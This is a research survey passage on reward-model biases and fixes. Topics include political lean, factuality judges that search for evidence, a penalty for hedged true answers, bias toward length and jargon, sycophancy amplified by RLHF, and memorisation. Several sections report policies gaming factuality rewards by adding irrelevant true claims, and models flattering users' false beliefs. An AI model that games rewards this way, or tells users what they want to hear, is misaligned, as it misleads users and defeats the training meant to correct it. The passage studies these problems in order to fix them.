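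Editing internal representations can also repair a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues located the direction for an unwanted feature and removed it before the model computed its score. This reduced biases about length, expressed uncertainty and the order of options, but did not fix the bias towards agreeing with the user. On questions that the five reward models could answer correctly by themselves, they preferred a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement made them less likely to prefer a user's suggestion even when it was right.

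## Reward models trained to tell true answers from false ones

The reward models in GENIES learned from answers that did or did not follow an instruction, so any skill at judging truth was a side effect. A more direct approach is to train on pairs in which the chosen answer is true and the rejected one is false. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues did this with four collections of facts in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), then tested the reward models on political statements. Earlier research had found that language models lean left after fine-tuning. Ordinary preference data mixes helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, so the team trained on truthfulness alone to see whether the lean would remain.

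### Training on facts and testing on politics

The first three collections were TruthfulQA, FEVER and SciQ. FEVER contains statements about people, films and other subjects from Wikipedia, and SciQ contains science questions. The team made the fourth collection by having GPT-4 and Gemini write simple statements, keeping 2,000 true and 2,000 false ones, and pairing them at random. They read several hundred of the statements and judged 90–95% to be objectively true or false.

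They trained reward models from Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's pretraining data is public. They trained each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset five times, on different splits of the data.

For the test, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. In a pair about clean energy, the left-leaning statement is that investment will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. The researchers released the pairs as TwinViews-13k. They report asking for statements of similar style and length, but the prompt they published doesn't include that request.

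In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements received higher scores on average, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data, from the RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraFeedback projects, also scored left-leaning statements higher. The gap was wider for the larger models, but these models also differ in training data and method, so size may not be the reason.

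The lean varied by topic. The team fitted a regression with one coefficient for a statement's political lean and another for how that lean interacts with each topic. The table shows their sum for each topic. A negative number means the left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different score scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Topic | Public reward models | Models trained on facts |
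|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The public models favoured the right on only one of the 15 listed topics, taxation. The models trained on facts favoured the right most clearly on the death penalty.

### What might cause the lean

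Openly political content in the training data can't explain much of this result, because the team removed the political examples it found before training the models described above. A keyword search followed by manual checks had found such content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change.

Wording is harder to rule out as a cause of the political lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more negations, a reward model could learn to penalise negation and so appear to lean left. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier that only counts sequences of up to three words. On the generated facts, it leaned the same way as the reward models, so wording may well explain that part of the result. On the other three datasets, the classifier's lean had no clear relationship to that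 of the reward models.

This test only detects patterns that a word-counting classifier can learn. Seven of the ten false FEVER statements printed in the paper deny or restrict something, while none of the ten true ones does. One false statement, for example, calls the sprinter Usain Bolt incapable of competing in sports. Many of the right-leaning statements printed from TwinViews likewise object to something that the left-leaning statement proposes. A neural network could learn to give low scores to denials and objections however they are worded, and the classifier would miss this.

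The lean might also come from pretraining, if the base model already associates factual writing with left-leaning views. Christian and colleagues propose pretraining as the cause, which the study left open, but their experiments on inherited values didn't test political positions. All 12 models trained on facts come from the Pythia family, so their results can't show how different pretraining would have affected the lean. A first check would be to measure which statement in each pair Pythia assigns a higher probability to before any reward training.

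Finally, the left-leaning statements may be more accurate on some topics, so a reward model that had learned to recognise truth should score them higher. If so, the gap should be largest on topics with a strong factual component, such as climate change. The public models fit this pattern, but in the models trained on facts the gap on climate change is small, and the largest is on labour unions. This is some evidence against the explanation, though it isn't conclusive, because small models trained on unrelated facts may have learned little about the climate. Many of the statements are also about what *should* happen, so they are neither true nor false, and TwinViews has no labels for accuracy.

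The study therefore shows that a reward model can have a political lean even if its training data contains almost no politics. It doesn't show that the truth leans left, or even that training on truth caused the lean. To test whether the training caused it, the team would have needed to train the same Pythia models on pairs unrelated to truth and compare the results.

"Left-leaning" may also be too simple a description, because a reward model can evidently prefer left-leaning slogans without matching the opinions of left-leaning people. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven public reward models, including two of the three above, on multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. The models' scores for the answers, converted into percentages, most closely matched the opinions of people from the South and people with less formal education. They were a poorer match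 for groups with more extreme ideologies.

### Does learning one kind of truth help with another?

If the 12 models learned to recognise truth in general, a model trained on FEVER should also do well on SciQ. Fulay and colleagues don't report this comparison, and they acknowledge that their models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead. Other researchers have tested transfer between truthfulness datasets, but with classifiers that use a language model's internal activity, not with reward models.

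Results on transfer between datasets are mixed. In *CHAIR* (2025), a classifier trained on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, raised Llama 3's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 9 percentage points, almost as much as the 11 points from training on TruthfulQA itself. Training on TruthfulQA raised accuracy on MMLU by only 2 points, compared with 11 from training on MMLU. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) found that features chosen on one dataset did better than chance on others, but generally worse than features chosen with 30 labelled examples from the dataset being tested.

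How well a classifier generalises also depends on the type of falsehood it is trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, classifiers trained on any one of five types of truth transferred well to the other four. Classifiers trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five types. Training on all the types together worked well on every dataset, which suggests that variety in the training data matters more than the choice of any one dataset.

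There is evidence that labels for factual accuracy give policies a useful training signal that ordinary preferences lack. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) compared two versions of DPO on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The standard version lowered multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 50.0% to 47.2%, while the version with factuality labels raised it to 58.5%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the result comes from one model and a benchmark with known quirks of wording.

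### Giving the reward model a document to check against

An ordinary reward model can't look anything up, so it can only recognise a false statement if the relevant facts are in its weights or its input. Artificial falsehoods make recognising false statements look easier than it is. Some wrong answers in SciQ put an unsuitable word into a correct sentence, such as the claim that "protective energy" melts ice. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared sources of false answers and found that reward models had more trouble with errors that language models made naturally than with errors they were told to make.

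One solution is to put the facts in the prompt. In *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) built 33,000 training pairs from three tasks: answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data and summarising BBC articles. For each prompt, two models drawn at random from a pool of 12 wrote answers. OpenAI's o3 compared the answers mainly on unsupported claims and completeness, but also on conciseness and, for question answering, on whether they cited their sources. The label was the majority of three such judgements. On 300 pairs that people also judged, the labels agreed with the human majority 81% of the time.

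A Bradley-Terry reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and trained on these pairs ranked 85.9% of new pairs correctly. On the same test, the best of eight public reward models scored 78.1% and the others scored between 72.9% and 76.0%, although all eight had scored between 88.8% and 94.4% on RewardBench. The public model that did best on the new test had the lowest RewardBench score of the eight. Adding the training pairs to 50,000 general ones raised accuracy on the new test from 74.0% to 86.0% without reducing accuracy on RewardBench, so the model had not learned this skill from the general data alone.

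However, the comparison favours the new model because o3 labelled both the training and the test pairs. The new model's judgements match o3's slightly more often than people's do, so it has probably learned some of o3's preferences as well as how to check an answer against a document. The labels also measure faithfulness to the document more than truth. The instructions require an answer to follow the document even where the document contradicts the model's prior knowledge, so an answer that repeats a document's mistake counts as correct.

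Zhang and colleagues also tested their reward model on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts from long texts. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write four answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Compared with writing a single answer, this raised performance from 38.3 to 46.4 on HotpotQA and from 14.6 to 24.9 on MuSiQue. These gains are good evidence that the reward model is useful on new tasks. The team didn't repeat the test with another reward model, so the results don't show how much the new training data contributed.

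### Letting the judge search for evidence

Reward models often aren't given the document they need to check an answer. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search Wikipedia, arXiv and the medical database PubMed before choosing the better of two answers. The model outputs a choice and a short explanation instead of a score, so it is closer to an LLM judge than to the reward models described so far.

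The team generated its 27,000 training pairs without human labels. A language model wrote a question about a document, then answered it twice, once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document counted as the better one. During reinforcement learning, the judge earned a reward for choosing that answer and, only when it chose correctly, a bonus for using the right search tool. Without the bonus, the judge tended to stop searching and guess. When the team gave the bonus regardless of the choice, the judge searched far too much.

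These are the accuracies on new pairs made in the same way:

| Judge | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model (27 billion parameters) | 45.2% | 55.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% |
| RM-R1, a judge trained to reason | 55.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% |
| RM-R1 after training on the new pairs, without search | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% |
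| OpenReward | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that search helps a lot, though the two judges were also trained differently. OpenReward's accuracy may not all come from checking facts. On the medical pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1 without search chose the "better" answer only 33% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36%. Strong models rarely do so much worse than chance by accident, so these two probably preferred some regular feature of the answers written without a document, such as greater detail. A judge trained on thousands of these pairs can learn to reject answers with that feature without checking any facts.

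Results on other data are therefore more informative. On PandaLM, a collection of general comparisons, OpenReward scored 79.4%, while four other trained judges scored between 72.4% and 77.7%. On RewardBench it scored 77.7%, slightly below the best of the four, which scored 78.5% after training on 420,000 examples, about 15 times as many as OpenReward. OpenReward clearly generalises beyond its training pairs, but neither benchmark mainly tests factual accuracy.

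Hu and colleagues also used OpenReward to choose preference pairs from UltraFeedback and trained policies on them with DPO. The larger policy's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 39.0% to 43.3%, compared with 41.0% when RM-R1 was used to choose the pairs. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, stayed at about 50% and was slightly higher with RM-R1's pairs. UltraFeedback includes the TruthfulQA questions, so unless the team removed them, the TruthfulQA result isn't a test on new questions.

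Rewards based on fact-checking can also be overoptimised. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward that depends on how many claims in an answer are supported by evidence. The reward hardly distinguished relevant claims from irrelevant ones, so a policy could raise its score by adding true statements unrelated to the question. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) observed similar behaviour with a different factuality score, and found that the policy also tended to replace informative details with trivially true generalities.

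### Confident false answers and hedged true ones

A reward model that cannot check a claim may rely on how confidently the answer states it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82 and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. In the preference data, human raters were similarly averse to expressions of doubt but did not prefer emphatic certainty.

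Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached confidence ratings to answers from RewardBench. They compared two copies of the same answer, one with a rating of 7 to 10 and the other with a rating of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even for answers that the benchmark labels as the worse of a pair.

Fein and colleagues directly compared confident false answers with hedged true ones, which neither earlier experiment did. They used five public reward models and four sets of questions. The false answer was a plain "The answer is …", and the true one began by saying that the writer was not entirely sure. The table shows how often the hedged true answer scored higher.

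| Reward model | School mathematics | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 26.5% | 46.3% | 66.8% | 43.0% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 47.1% | 55.6% | 62.8% | 46.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 25.4% | 30.9% | 24.4% | 31.7% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 35.1% | 56.8% | 77.7% | 38.6% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 32.0% | 46.0% | 40.1% | 42.3% |

In 15 of the 20 cases, the reward model scored the confident false answer above the hedged true one more often than the reverse. Some of these errors are not due to hedging, as the OpenAssistant model does poorly on these questions even without it. But hedging the true answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 27.1 points for the Llama-based Skywork model, which then topped the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

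Some penalty for hedging is defensible on statistical grounds. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that when language models hedged without being asked to, their answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without a hedge. A hedge could therefore reasonably count as weak evidence of a mistake when a reward model can't otherwise tell whether an answer is right. However, about three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a confident tone is little indication that an answer is true. The penalty is also not defensible when both answers are false, because the hedged one is then less misleading. Yet the reward models scored the unhedged false answer higher in 19 of the 20 cases, and the Llama-based Skywork model did so for over 99% of the mathematics questions.

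Both teams found ways to reduce the penalty. Leng and colleagues trained existing reward models further on preference pairs with confidence ratings attached, using the loss

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(y^+_{\text{high}}) - r(y^+_{\text{low}})\big) - \ln \sigma\big(r(y^-_{\text{low}}) - r(y^-_{\text{high}})\big)$$

The first term rewards high confidence in the chosen answer $y^+$, and the second rewards low confidence in the rejected answer $y^-$. RLHF with the corrected reward model produced a policy whose stated confidence matched its accuracy better than after ordinary RLHF. The method needs no new labels, but it treats the preferred answer as correct, so it would reward confidence in a false answer wherever annotators preferred one.

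Fein and colleagues instead removed the direction for hedging from the reward model's internal representations. The Llama-based Skywork model then scored the hedged true answer above the plain false one on 68.1% of the mathematics questions, up from 26.5%, and on 73.0% of the MMLU questions, up from 46.3%. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, from 89.4% to 89.3%, so the penalty for hedging had contributed almost nothing to its performance there.

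## Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness in models trained on the Skywork data

Features of wording other than hedging can also change a reward model's score more than they should. The best known is length. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, credit Singhal and colleagues (2024) with showing that reward models often score longer answers higher whether or not they are more helpful. One early correction subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character in the answer.

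Researchers usually call flattery sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed HH-RLHF and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising against reward models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

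Most of this work examined one feature at a time. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same method to measure five: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork collection, and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

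### Rewriting each answer twice

Answers with lists may also differ in length or accuracy from answers without them, so comparing the two groups' average scores would not isolate the effect of lists. The team therefore used a method from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model rewrites an answer to exaggerate one feature and leave everything else alone.

In practice the rewriter changes other things too. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. The remedy is to have it rewrite the new version again, this time to remove the feature, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Suppose that a list is worth 0.3 points to a reward model and a typo costs 0.5:

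| Version | List? | Typo? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Yes | 1.0 |
| First rewrite | Yes | No | 1.8 |
| Second rewrite | No | No | 1.5 |

Comparing the first rewrite with the original would suggest that the list is worth 0.8 points. Comparing it with the second rewrite gives the correct 0.3. For an answer $y$ that lacks the feature, the estimate is

$$\delta = r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

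where $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ rewrites the answer to add the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ rewrites it to remove the feature. Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is unbiased under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the feature.

The first assumption is doubtful for some of the five features, because the two instructions are not always opposites. For vagueness, the first instruction is to give a broad overview and the second is to go into more depth on one point, so the study compares vague answers with deliberately specific ones. For jargon, the second instruction is to use language that a non-expert can easily understand, so the study compares technical answers with deliberately plain ones. In the printed example for vagueness, the vague answer is also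 a list of labelled points while the specific one is prose, so a preference for structure may account for some of the apparent preference for vagueness.

### Skew and miscalibration

The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For flattery, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy compared to classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language technology. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

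Let $\Delta_i$ be the score of the exaggerated answer in pair $i$ minus the score of the other answer, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the majority preferred the exaggerated answer and 0 if not. The two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\Delta_i > 0), \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\mathbb{1}(\Delta_i > 0) - h_i\big|$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\Delta_i > 0)$ is 1 if the reward model prefers the exaggerated answer and 0 otherwise. Skew is how often it does so, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. (Elsewhere the word usually refers to a model's confidence, which plays no part here.)

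A reward model can prefer a feature as often as people do, but in different pairs of answers. For example, if people prefer the flattering answer in pairs 1 to 5 out of ten, and a reward model prefers it in pairs 4 to 8, both have a skew of 50%. But they disagree on six of the ten pairs, so miscalibration is 60%.

### Results for the five features

The reward models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs. People preferred it about equally often, and miscalibration was only about 15%. The models preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They also preferred the vague answer about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness, and averaged 39.4% across all five features.

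These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. If a reward model and a group of people each independently chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, they would disagree on about 19% of pairs, so the observed 15% is only slightly better. For jargon, independent choices at the observed rates would differ on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models had apparently learned nothing about when people find technical language appropriate.

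The human judgements are also noisier for some features than for others. The published agreement rates imply that the three judges were unanimous on about 57% of the vagueness pairs with a clear majority, but on only 22% of those for flattery and 16% of those for length. Three judges choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time, so disagreeing with the majority on a single length or flattery pair is weak evidence of a mistake. The vagueness labels seem more reliable, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves and knew what they were testing.

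The reward models preferred the flattering answer about as often as people did, which was roughly half the time. The LLM judges preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. Despite having a similar overall rate to people, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of these pairs of answers.

Reward models can also have biases beyond these five features. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used a language model to propose and refine possible biases, and found that a newer Skywork model often wrongly favours answers with redundant spacing or invented content.

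### Flattery when the user is wrong

The flattery pairs mostly concern opinions, and the rewrites only make the tone more agreeable. Agreement does more harm when the user has stated something false, but Fein and colleagues found that reward models often favour it even then. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measured how this preference affects the answers that optimisation selects.

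Researchers took factual questions from sources including TruthfulQA and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored all 128. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the belief had the higher average score.

The effect on a policy follows from the RLHF objective. Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with the false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the correcting ones, with $\beta$ again the price of moving away from the starting policy. In the ideal solution the share of agreeing answers changes by

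$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

If $m_1$ is 2 and $m_0$ is 1, a policy that agrees with the false belief 20% of the time will agree 33% of the time. When the policy almost never agrees, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and the reward model's preference does little harm. The exponential also gives very high scores extra weight, so a few such scores for answers that agree with the belief can raise $p$ even when answers that correct it score higher on average.

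Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of the effect with best-of-N sampling. As N grew, agreement became more common where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and less common where correcting answers did. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop the increase, which is $\beta \ln(m_1/m_0)$ whenever $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. They did not test this penalty, which would require a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief.

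### Did the training labels teach these preferences?

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection to look for the source of the five preferences. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

They then measured each feature's correlation with preferences in the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 with human labels and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The difference in sign matters more than the difference in size, because the features slightly put people off on average but made reward models more likely to prefer an answer.

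Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in the training data. This explanation fits the results for jargon well, but those for vagueness less well. Vagueness correlated about equally with the training labels and the new human judgements, and people did not share the reward models' preference for vague answers. The base model may be another source, since Christian and colleagues traced other preferences to pretraining.

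The study also describes the training labels as human preferences, but most of them come from ArmoRM. Of the 13,930 pairs that Liu and colleagues credit to people, 6,709 come from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *WildGuard* that GPT-4 labelled the answers in the dataset's training set. People checked a sample of 500 items and agreed with GPT-4 on 82% to 95%, depending on the question. The Skywork team then applied a rule that prefers refusals to harmful prompts and compliance with harmless ones.

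Only the 7,221 pairs from HelpSteer2, about 9% of the collection, record preferences that people expressed directly. The 65.5% figure for structured answers may therefore reflect ArmoRM's scoring more than human preferences, and a reward model trained on these pairs partly learns to imitate an older one. The four reward models favoured longer answers even though the collection includes 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset of polished answers with specific errors, designed to counter biases such as the preference for length.

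### Training on pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing examples to the training data. They selected Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add an exaggerated form of it to the rejected answer. They left the chosen answer unchanged and still treated it as better. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary pairs.

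Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The results for each feature, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, are less uniform:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
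| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Agreement with people clearly improves only for vagueness and jargon. The small increases in disagreement for structure and flattery could be chance, but the training pairs could also explain them. The answer with the feature loses in every new pair, so the reward model can learn to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it. This helps when the model favoured the feature too much, but it already matched people's preference for structure and favoured flattery slightly less than people did.

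GPT-4o produced both the new training pairs and the test pairs from the same kind of instructions, so some of the improvement may come from recognising GPT-4o's way of exaggerating. The study also did not compare these reward models with ones given the same amount of ordinary extra data.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, provide that comparison. They trained a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one answer, and checked explanations by adding the supposed feature to the losing answer and removing it from the winning one. In one reward model this turned up six suspicious preferences, including padding, polished language, repetition of the user's own details and precise statements of uncertainty. The team then wrote these features into rejected answers from the Skywork collection and trained three reward models on the result. They tested them on two benchmarks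 of resistance to such features:

| Reward model | Test | Before | After general data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, Llama 3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
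| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

Targeted pairs did better than ordinary preference pairs in every comparison, on tests that the team had not built from its own rewrites. But on RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs produced at least 60% of the gain from targeted pairs in each case. The newest of the three reward models, which was already the most robust, gained about one point from either kind of data.

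### Changing the score without retraining

Shinoda and colleagues intervene when the reward model scores an answer, without changing its training. They ran 500 RewardBench examples through each reward model and recorded how active each neuron was at the end of the answer. They then looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scores a new answer, the method fixes those neurons at their median values, so they contribute the same values for both answers in a pair.

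The team applied this to FsfairX and to GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model also included in the five-feature study. The intervention affected 1.7% of GRM's neurons and under 0.1% of FsfairX's. Accuracy on the rest of RewardBench rose by less than 0.2 points for both. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each character raised FsfairX's accuracy much more, from 86.7% to 89.7%, but lowered it somewhat on pairs in which the longer answer was better. On RM-Bench, which tests robustness to style, the length penalty likewise helped when the better answer was plain and hurt when it was elaborate.

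The side effects are clearer in policies trained using the reward models. Shinoda and colleagues used the reward models to choose preference pairs from answers to UltraFeedback prompts, then trained chat models on those pairs with DPO. When GRM with a length penalty chose the pairs, Gemma 2 wrote much shorter answers but used 0.66 exclamation marks per answer instead of 0.50. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the general problem that correcting one bias redirects optimisation pressure elsewhere. The neuron method did not noticeably increase exclamation marks, but it shortened the answers by less than 2%.

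If reward models paid less attention to appearance, they might pay more to whether an answer is true. The team tested this by measuring the trained policies on TruthfulQA:

| Policy | Reward model that chose the pairs | Without the intervention | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GRM | 58.5 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | FsfairX | 59.2 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GRM | 62.8 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | FsfairX | 60.0 | 60.4 |

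The TruthfulQA score rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points in three of the four cases and fell by 0.3 in the other. One point is about eight questions, so these differences could easily be chance. The FsfairX results are especially hard to credit to the method, because the intervention barely changed how often FsfairX chose the longer or more heavily formatted answer. The intervention did reduce GRM's preference for length, paragraphs and exclamation marks, and both GRM policies improved slightly, so GRM is better evidence for a link between ignoring style and rewarding truth.

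## What reward models memorise from two datasets of human ratings

A reward model can rank its training pairs correctly because it has learned something general about good answers, or because it has memorised the pairs. Only general learning helps with new questions. To tell the two apart, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (*What do Reward Models Memorize?*, 2026) trained many reward models on overlapping parts of the same data and compared the models that had trained on a pair with those that had not. Their data came from PRISM and Community Alignment, in which people talk to chatbots and judge the replies to their own messages.

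### Counterfactual memorisation

For each pair, the researchers calculate

$$\text{memorisation} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training data}\big]}_{\text{fit}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair not in training data}\big]}_{\text{generalisation}}$$

where $p(y^+ \succ y^-)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that a reward model gives to the recorded choice, and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over models.

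Suppose models trained on a pair give the recorded choice an average probability of 0.95 (fit), and models trained without that pair give it 0.60 (generalisation). Memorisation is the difference, 0.35, which is how much training on the pair raised the probability. A pair with a fit of 0.55 and a generalisation of 0.20 has the same memorisation, although the models barely rank it correctly even after training on it. The researchers therefore also analyse fit and generalisation separately.

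The measure comes from Vitaly Feldman's work on classifiers. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) adapted it to language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents. Memorisation was high for unusual formats and fairly high for news reports of specific events. It was low for template text with many near-copies, because removing one copy makes little difference. It also tended to be low for text that the models predicted well whether or not they had trained on it. Ideally, a reward model would similarly use general rules for easy pairs and memorise the exceptions.

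### Training 25 models on each dataset

In PRISM, a person first rates up to four answers from a pool of 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The model with the highest-rated answer then writes both answers in each later turn. This gave Verhoeven and colleagues 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people. In Community Alignment, a single Llama model writes four answers and the person picks a favourite, which makes three pairs. The researchers took 137,000 pairs from the English conversations of about 770 people in India and the United States.

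The researchers trained 25 reward models on each dataset. For every person, 20 of the models trained on all of that person's pairs and the other five on none. This stops a model from learning someone's tastes from one conversation and applying them to a held-out one. But the models that trained on a pair had also trained on the same person's other pairs, so some of the measured memorisation may be knowledge of that person's tastes. The researchers think this effect is small, because memorisation varied much more among one person's pairs than between people.

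All the models trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on new pairs was highest after one. It then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The extra training was deliberately included to study memorisation. A developer would normally stop earlier and probably get a model that had memorised less.

### Linking memorisation to features

To find out which pairs the models memorise, the team measured 84 features of every answer, including length, emotion, politeness and whether it complied with the request. The measurements came from standard language tools and other language models. The team then calculated the difference in each feature between the two answers in a pair, and added the datasets' information on raters, ratings and the models that wrote the answers.

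A small neural network learned to predict fit, generalisation and memorisation from these features. The team used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction into contributions:

$$\hat{y}_i = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_{ij}$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the average prediction and $\phi_{ij}$ is the contribution of feature $j$ to the prediction for pair $i$. If the network predicted memorisation of 0.10 on average and 0.25 for one pair, SHAP might attribute +0.12 to the gap between the human ratings, +0.05 to the models that wrote the answers and −0.02 to length.

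The table shows the average size of the contributions from selected groups of features, ignoring their sign.

| Dataset | Features | Fit | Generalisation | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Which models wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| | Gap between human ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| | Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| | Compliance, disclaimers and similar | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
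| | Rater's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| | Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Community Alignment | Gap between human preferences | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| | Rater's background | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| | Length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| | Compliance, disclaimers and similar | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| | Sycophancy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

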